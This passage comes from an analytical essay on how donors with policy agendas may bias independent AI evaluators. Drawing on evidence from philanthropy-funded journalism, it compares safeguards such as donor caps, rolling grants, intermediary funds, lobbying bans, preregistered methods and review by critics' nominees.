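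Funders reported more influence than newsrooms did. Of the 35 funders that ever saw work before publication, about half told NORC that grantees changed it at least sometimes in response to their comments. Fewer than 1% of newsrooms said they made such changes that often. Both could be right, since the two groups weren't matched, but Poynter (2016) reported a similar pattern in an earlier survey. Funders in that survey were much more likely than grantees to say that funders steered coverage in conversation. Researchers studying donors' influence on AI evaluators should therefore put questions to the donors as well as the evaluators.

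Interviews support the idea that funders' influence is mostly indirect. In *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism*, Scott, Bunce and Wright (2019) drew on 74 interviews with foundations and the journalists they supported, and found that the foundations generally didn't try to influence content directly, but that their money changed how journalists understood and practised their work. In a review of the research, *Examining the Journalism Philanthropy Model*, Lincoln (2025) reports that journalists spent more time on fundraising and marketing, were more concerned with having an impact, and organised more of their coverage around themes.

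Ferrucci and Nelson, who also studied foundation-funded newsrooms, are more critical. They argue that newsrooms have long treated advertisers' influence on editorial decisions as unethical, whereas foundation money is "often premised on editorial influence". Nieman Lab (2020) contrasts the foundation with a car dealer who uses his advertising budget to stop an investigation of car dealers. The foundation makes no threat, but its grant comes with expectations. An AI evaluator that accepts money to study deception may have no staff left to test whether a model gives bad medical advice.

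These surveys and interviews didn't measure whether the coverage was accurate, so they are evidence about which subjects get covered, not about whether the findings are biased. Their evidence on public trust is mixed. Lincoln cites a survey in which American adults considered foundation-funded journalism considerably more trustworthy than journalism funded by advertising. But the survey didn't compare foundations that campaign with those that don't. Lincoln also describes a study of the Gates Foundation, which funds both reporting on global health and organisations that work on it. Journalists funded by the foundation worried that audiences would think they were compromised.

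The public television station WNET took money from the Arnold Foundation for a series called "Pension Peril" while the foundation was promoting changes to public pensions. Less than three months after the series began, the Columbia Journalism Review reports, WNET said it would return the gift to remove any perception that the foundation's interests had influenced the reporting. The magazine calls such cases rare. An AI evaluator could return a grant for the same reason only if it could afford to lose the money.

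### The rules newsrooms adopted

The Institute for Nonprofit News (INN), a network of about 500 American newsrooms, has stricter rules on advocacy than AEF-1. Under INN's *Membership Standards*, a newsroom can't advocate specific policies, except those on press freedom and the public's access to information. If it belongs to a larger charity with another mission, the newsroom and the charity should keep their money separate, the editorial staff should not report to the charity's board, and donors should be able to choose which one they support. Newsrooms generally name everyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year, and anonymous gifts should generally be no more than 15% of revenue.

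INN also turns applicants away. InfluenceWatch's *Institute for Nonprofit News*, a profile on a website that is often critical of such groups, quotes INN's explanation of why it accepted only 48% of applicants in 2023. Common reasons included too much anonymous money and a lack of editorial independence, for instance because a newsroom was part of an advocacy group. AEF-1, by contrast, lets evaluators complete their own checklists, so an evaluator can publish a generous reading of its own conflicts without the risk of being refused membership.

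Many newsrooms copy INN's model policy on editorial independence. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* gives donors no right to review or influence content. JJIE, a news site about juvenile justice, adds in its version, *Editorial Independence*, that it may consider donations for coverage of particular topics. A donor who can't change an article can therefore still decide that a newsroom will write 20 articles about prisons and none about schools.

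INN's rules cover advocacy by the newsroom and its parent organisation, so a donor may still fund campaigners elsewhere. INN also concedes that outsiders can't tell how well a firewall works, and it trusts donor disclosure more. The experiments described earlier weaken the case for relying on disclosure, because people who learn of a conflict often can't tell how much to discount what they read.

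### How long an evaluator could survive without its main donor

Suppose an evaluator spends $50 million a year, has $25 million in reserve, and gets $30 million of its annual budget from a donor that also funds advocates. If the donor left and the evaluator kept spending at the same rate, the reserve would cover the gap for 10 months. If the evaluator had capped the donor's annual gift at $12.5 million, a quarter of its budget, and raised the other $17.5 million elsewhere, the reserve would last two years.

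Two years is long enough to finish most projects and look for new funding. After 10 months the evaluator would have to start laying off staff, and its managers would know this whenever they worded a finding. But the calculation assumes the other donors stay.

| What happens | Yearly gap | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The donor gives $30 million and leaves | $30 million | 10 months |
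| The capped donor leaves alone | $12.5 million | 24 months |
| The capped donor leaves and takes half of the new money with it | $21.25 million | 14 months |
| The capped donor leaves and all the new donors follow | $30 million | 10 months |
| AI shares fall, and the capped donor and all the new donors halve their gifts | $15 million | 20 months |

Donors who share the first one's views could easily leave when it does. They might take advice from the same people, and a report that called a popular AI safety bill useless might annoy all of them. The cap would then not help the evaluator, even though its donor list looked more varied. If the donors' wealth consisted of AI shares, a fall in share prices would reduce all their gifts together. The resulting gap would be $15 million, the same as if the original donor had halved its $30 million gift.

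This is a realistic worry. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluators and funders behind 519 evaluations that AI companies had cited in 75 system cards, the reports they publish about their models. The companies carried out 68% themselves. Funding for the outside evaluators was concentrated in a small set of recurring sources, more so than chance would produce. On a fundraising page, METR credits a wide range of independent donors with keeping its evaluations independent, but its donor list doesn't give gift sizes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it would meet a 25% cap or how many of its donors might leave together.

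A useful cap would apply to groups of connected donors as well as to individuals. An evaluator could count two donors as one if the same adviser directs both, or if most of their wealth is in the same company. It could also ask whether an unwelcome finding would probably upset both.

### Money that a donor can't quickly take back

Long grants protect an evaluator without requiring new donors. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats an evaluator as controlling its resources if nobody can withdraw them at will during the funded period. It therefore counts philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control, and computing credits from companies as only partly so. This definition doesn't measure how evaluators behave, but it explains why a signed three-year grant is safer than a friendly donor's promise, which the donor can withdraw at will.

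The protection weakens as renewal approaches. If the donor in the example promised $30 million a year for three years, the evaluator would start with 46 months of funding, including its reserve, and end with only the 10 months in reserve. A rolling grant would avoid this. Each year the donor would either extend the grant by a year or give notice, and after notice the evaluator would still have two years of grant money plus its reserve, or 34 months to adjust. According to Media Impact Funders' *Journalism and Media Funding in Europe*, most grants from the European journalism funders it surveyed last two to three years, so rolling grants would be more generous than normal practice there.

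Unrestricted grants also leave the choice of question to the evaluator. Before choosing an evaluator, a donor can still guess what it will study, but can't make the money depend on a particular test. In NORC's survey, 77% of journalism funders had made project grants in the past year and 57% had made unrestricted ones.

An endowment would make the evaluator more independent, because it would live on investment income and never have to apply for renewal. But if it spent 4% of the endowment each year, it would need $750 million to replace the donor's $30 million a year. An endowment could also keep a bad evaluator running for decades. And if the donor gave Anthropic shares, the evaluator would have its own stake in Anthropic until it sold them.

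The board that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms is funded by something between a grant and an endowment. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust to fund the board for six years and can't take it back. Trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. But the board needs more money from Meta to continue, so the trust delays its dependence on Meta without ending it.

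### An intermediary fund

A donor could instead pay into an intermediary fund, whose board would decide which evaluators to support. Suppose the fund had $100 million a year, $30 million of it from the campaigning donor, and gave our evaluator $30 million. If the donor left and the fund cut every grant equally, the evaluator would lose $9 million a year, which its reserve could cover for 33 months. If the donor had supplied $90 million, the evaluator would lose $27 million a year, and the reserve would last 11 months. A fund with one dominant donor therefore offers little more security than a direct grant.

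Kalkar and colleagues give the most detailed plan for such a fund, although theirs would take compulsory fees from AI companies. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would choose among them and pay them. Members of the committee that assigns work would serve fixed terms and follow rules on when to step aside. Companies could give the committee technical advice but not vote. Several people who wrote the plan work for organisations that might carry out or support such evaluations, so they have an interest in its adoption. The rules would also suit donors. A foundation's AI experts could explain to the committee why a proposed test is weak, but could not block the grant.

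A similar argument has arisen over the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, whose funders include three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) want donors to pool their contributions so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work. They argue that "transparency reveals influence; structural separation is what limits it". They neither have nor claim to have evidence that the panel's donors influenced its report.

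Journalism has many intermediary organisations, but the surveys don't compare the work of newsrooms funded through them with the work of those funded directly. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, but the central pool there was one of several changes and replaced payments from the audited factories, so it gives only indirect support for pooling donors' money. A pool also moves the choice of questions from donors to the fund's board, which might choose much the same questions if its members were the donors' friends.

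### Separate grant staff and lobbying bans

A large donor could give its evaluation and advocacy grants separate staff and budgets. An advocacy officer angry that an evaluator's report had weakened a bill would then have no vote on the evaluator's next grant. The two teams would also need a rule against sharing unpublished findings. Otherwise, a campaign the donor funds could prepare its response before opponents had seen the report.

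Coefficient Giving's published conflict policy doesn't require it to keep its work on evaluator grants separate from its work on advocacy grants. The policy defines a conflict as a clash between an individual's private interests and their official duties, and tells grant staff to disclose ties such as close friendships and past employers. An officer who funded both an evaluator and a campaign would have nothing to declare, because both would be official work. Coefficient Giving may keep the work separate in practice, but a written rule would let outsiders hold it to that.

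Even with such a rule, outsiders would struggle to see whether the teams talked to each other, and both would still answer to the same wealthy people. The separation could also deprive evaluators of useful information, because grant staff who fund policy work know which questions legislators are asking. The donor could partly make up for this by publishing those questions for all evaluators.

A ban on lobbying is easier to check. Epoch AI, which has such a ban, may still describe a policy's consequences. For example, it might estimate how many developers a law would cover if it applied to models trained above a certain threshold of computing power, and point out that covering only a few would require a higher threshold. A legislator who wants a narrow law would find that almost as useful as a recommendation. The ban therefore limits how much evaluators can help legislators less than it might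 seem, though it stops the people who know the tests best from saying which law they would choose.

If evaluators banned themselves from lobbying, they would have to decide whether to make an exception for their own access to AI companies, as INN does for press freedom. They need access to do their work, but a law that guaranteed it would also bring them money and influence. A complete ban would therefore be more convincing, and other groups could make the case for access.

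The experiments on advocacy suggest that taking sides can reduce trust a lot, as *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden did, or hardly at all, so the benefit of banning advocacy by an evaluator would vary. Such a ban can address only the complaint that the evaluator itself takes sides, because a donor can still pay for campaigns elsewhere.

### Registering methods and inviting critics

An evaluator that registers its plan before testing has less freedom to choose a convenient answer later. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators bid for work by submitting such plans, and be paid only if they follow the plan or justify their changes. They would also forbid paying evaluators more for finding more failures, a safeguard suited to cases where donors want evidence of danger.

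The plan should fix the comparison, the number of attempts, the threshold and the treatment of uncertainty. In the earlier example, a model succeeded on 83 of 100 tasks, and its developer had promised extra safeguards above 80%. A plan might say that the evaluator will report a crossing only if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 80%. Since the interval starts at 74%, the evaluator would have to report that the data don't establish a crossing, whatever its donor hoped. A more cautious plan could treat any score above 80% as a warning, as long as the evaluator chose that rule before seeing the score.

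Publishing a plan in advance could help a company prepare its model for the test. The evaluator could avoid this by leaving a sealed, dated copy with an outside organisation and publishing the plan with the results. Some of the most important behaviours are ones that nobody thought to test for, so the evaluator should also be free to follow up surprises, as long as it labels those findings as unplanned.

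The evidence for registration comes from Oostrom's work on drug trials, which found that a sponsor's money had a smaller effect when a trial was registered, though registration may not be the whole reason. Registration does little about the choice of question, because an evaluator can register a fair test of whichever danger interests its donor. It also can't fix a weak test. Kalkar and colleagues want separate studies to establish what each method can reliably measure.

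Letting critics choose reviewers could address some of the problems that registration misses. The model is the Health Effects Institute's reanalysis of the Six Cities study. Our evaluator could set aside $2 million a year, or 4% of its budget, for checks proposed by reviewers whom the opposing sides nominate. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar reserve, with rules for when to release the money, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

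The reviewers could also propose new questions. If a critic thought the evaluator studied only dangers that suited its donor, part of the $2 million could pay to test, for example, whether a safeguard the donor supports makes a model less useful to doctors. This would give opponents a little influence over what the evaluator studies.

Critics could abuse the arrangement by repeatedly asking for more checks to delay an unwelcome report. The evaluator could prevent this by publishing on schedule and adding the reviewers' comments later. A company might also refuse access to reviewers it hadn't chosen.

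### The designs compared

In the table, "tested" means an experiment or a statistical comparison in another field has measured the effect. "Inferred" means the judgement is based on a related case, a mechanism or simple arithmetic, and "untested" means there is too little evidence to judge. Any specific cost amounts are for the invented evaluator.

| Design | Biased choice of question | Biased findings | Fear of losing the grant | Mistrust by political opponents | Donor's stake in the tested company | Main cost |
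|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on one donor's share | Untested | Untested | Inferred: helps if donors act separately | Untested | Inferred: helps if new donors don't hold the same shares | $17.5 million a year in new gifts |
| Long unrestricted grants or an endowment | Inferred: helps | Untested | Inferred: helps, but less as a fixed grant nears its end | Untested | Inferred: helps if the gift isn't in AI shares | The donor can't quickly drop a poor evaluator |
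| Intermediary fund | Untested | Inferred: may help | Inferred: helps if no donor dominates | Untested | Inferred: helps if no donor dominates | Another organisation to staff and supervise |
| Separate grant staff | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Inferred: no help | Duplicated work and less shared knowledge |
| Evaluator's ban on lobbying | Untested | Untested | Inferred: no help | Tested: mixed results | Inferred: no help | Legislators lose expert recommendations |
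| Registered methods and thresholds | Inferred: little help | Tested: probably helps | Inferred: no help | Untested | Inferred: makes leniency harder | A slower start to testing |
| Review by critics' nominees | Inferred: helps if they can add questions | Inferred: helps | Inferred: no help | Inferred: partly helps | Inferred: helps if the company's critics take part | $2 million a year, and more access to negotiate |

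Only two of the 35 judgements rest on direct tests, and neither test involved AI evaluators or donors with a cause. The table is therefore a better guide to how the designs should work than to how well they work in practice. It also shows why an evaluator would need to combine designs. For example, a cap with registered methods would address the fear of losing a grant and some of the bias in findings, but would do almost nothing about the choice of question.

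Kalkar and colleagues consider political and ideological conflicts harder to identify and contain than financial ones. Six of the seven designs mostly limit what donors can do or what evaluators can do with their results. Only review by critics' nominees brings in people who might notice an assumption the donor and evaluator share.

### Would strict separation starve the field?

Some of these designs could do more harm than good in a field this small. If our evaluator capped its main donor's share of the budget at 25% and found no new donors, its other supporters would still give $20 million a year. The main donor could then give only $6.7 million, so the budget would shrink from $50 million to $26.7 million. The evaluator would depend less on that donor but could do only about half as much work.

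Epoch AI would face an even larger cut. Its donors other than Coefficient Giving have given about $2.2 million in gifts with published amounts since 2022. Under a 25% cap, Coefficient Giving could have added about $740,000, compared with the $47.8 million it gave. Epoch AI could make up some of the difference through paid work for AI companies, but companies are the kind of funder with the best-documented effect on findings, while nobody has measured Coefficient Giving's effect.

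The supply of experts is limited too. Barnes writes that METR must compete with AI companies for staff because it needs people who understand the latest safety research. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described specialised evaluation organisations as much less established than ordinary security auditors, and found them only in the United States and Britain. If evaluators excluded everyone who had worked for an AI company, taken a safety donor's grant or argued for a policy, they might have too few people left to test the most capable models.

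These are strong objections to a sudden cap and to a ban on people with ties, but not to most of the other designs. Registering a plan and giving up lobbying place little burden on an evaluator. A rolling grant requires a donor to decide earlier, but not to give more each year. Evaluators can also keep experts with ties but restrict what they do, as the heart associations do on their guideline panels.

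A donor could introduce a cap slowly. Ours might reduce its gift by $3.5 million a year for five years, from $30 million to $12.5 million, and delay the next cut if the evaluator hadn't found enough new money. The donor could also offer to match gifts from people who don't share its views on AI policy, to help the evaluator raise that money.

New funding may be easier to find after the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI, but much of it would come from people who own shares in AI companies. An evaluator that replaced a campaigning donor with several of these people would trade one conflict of interest for another. It would do better to accept a smaller budget for a few years than to meet a cap that way, unless it could find donors who would sell their shares first.
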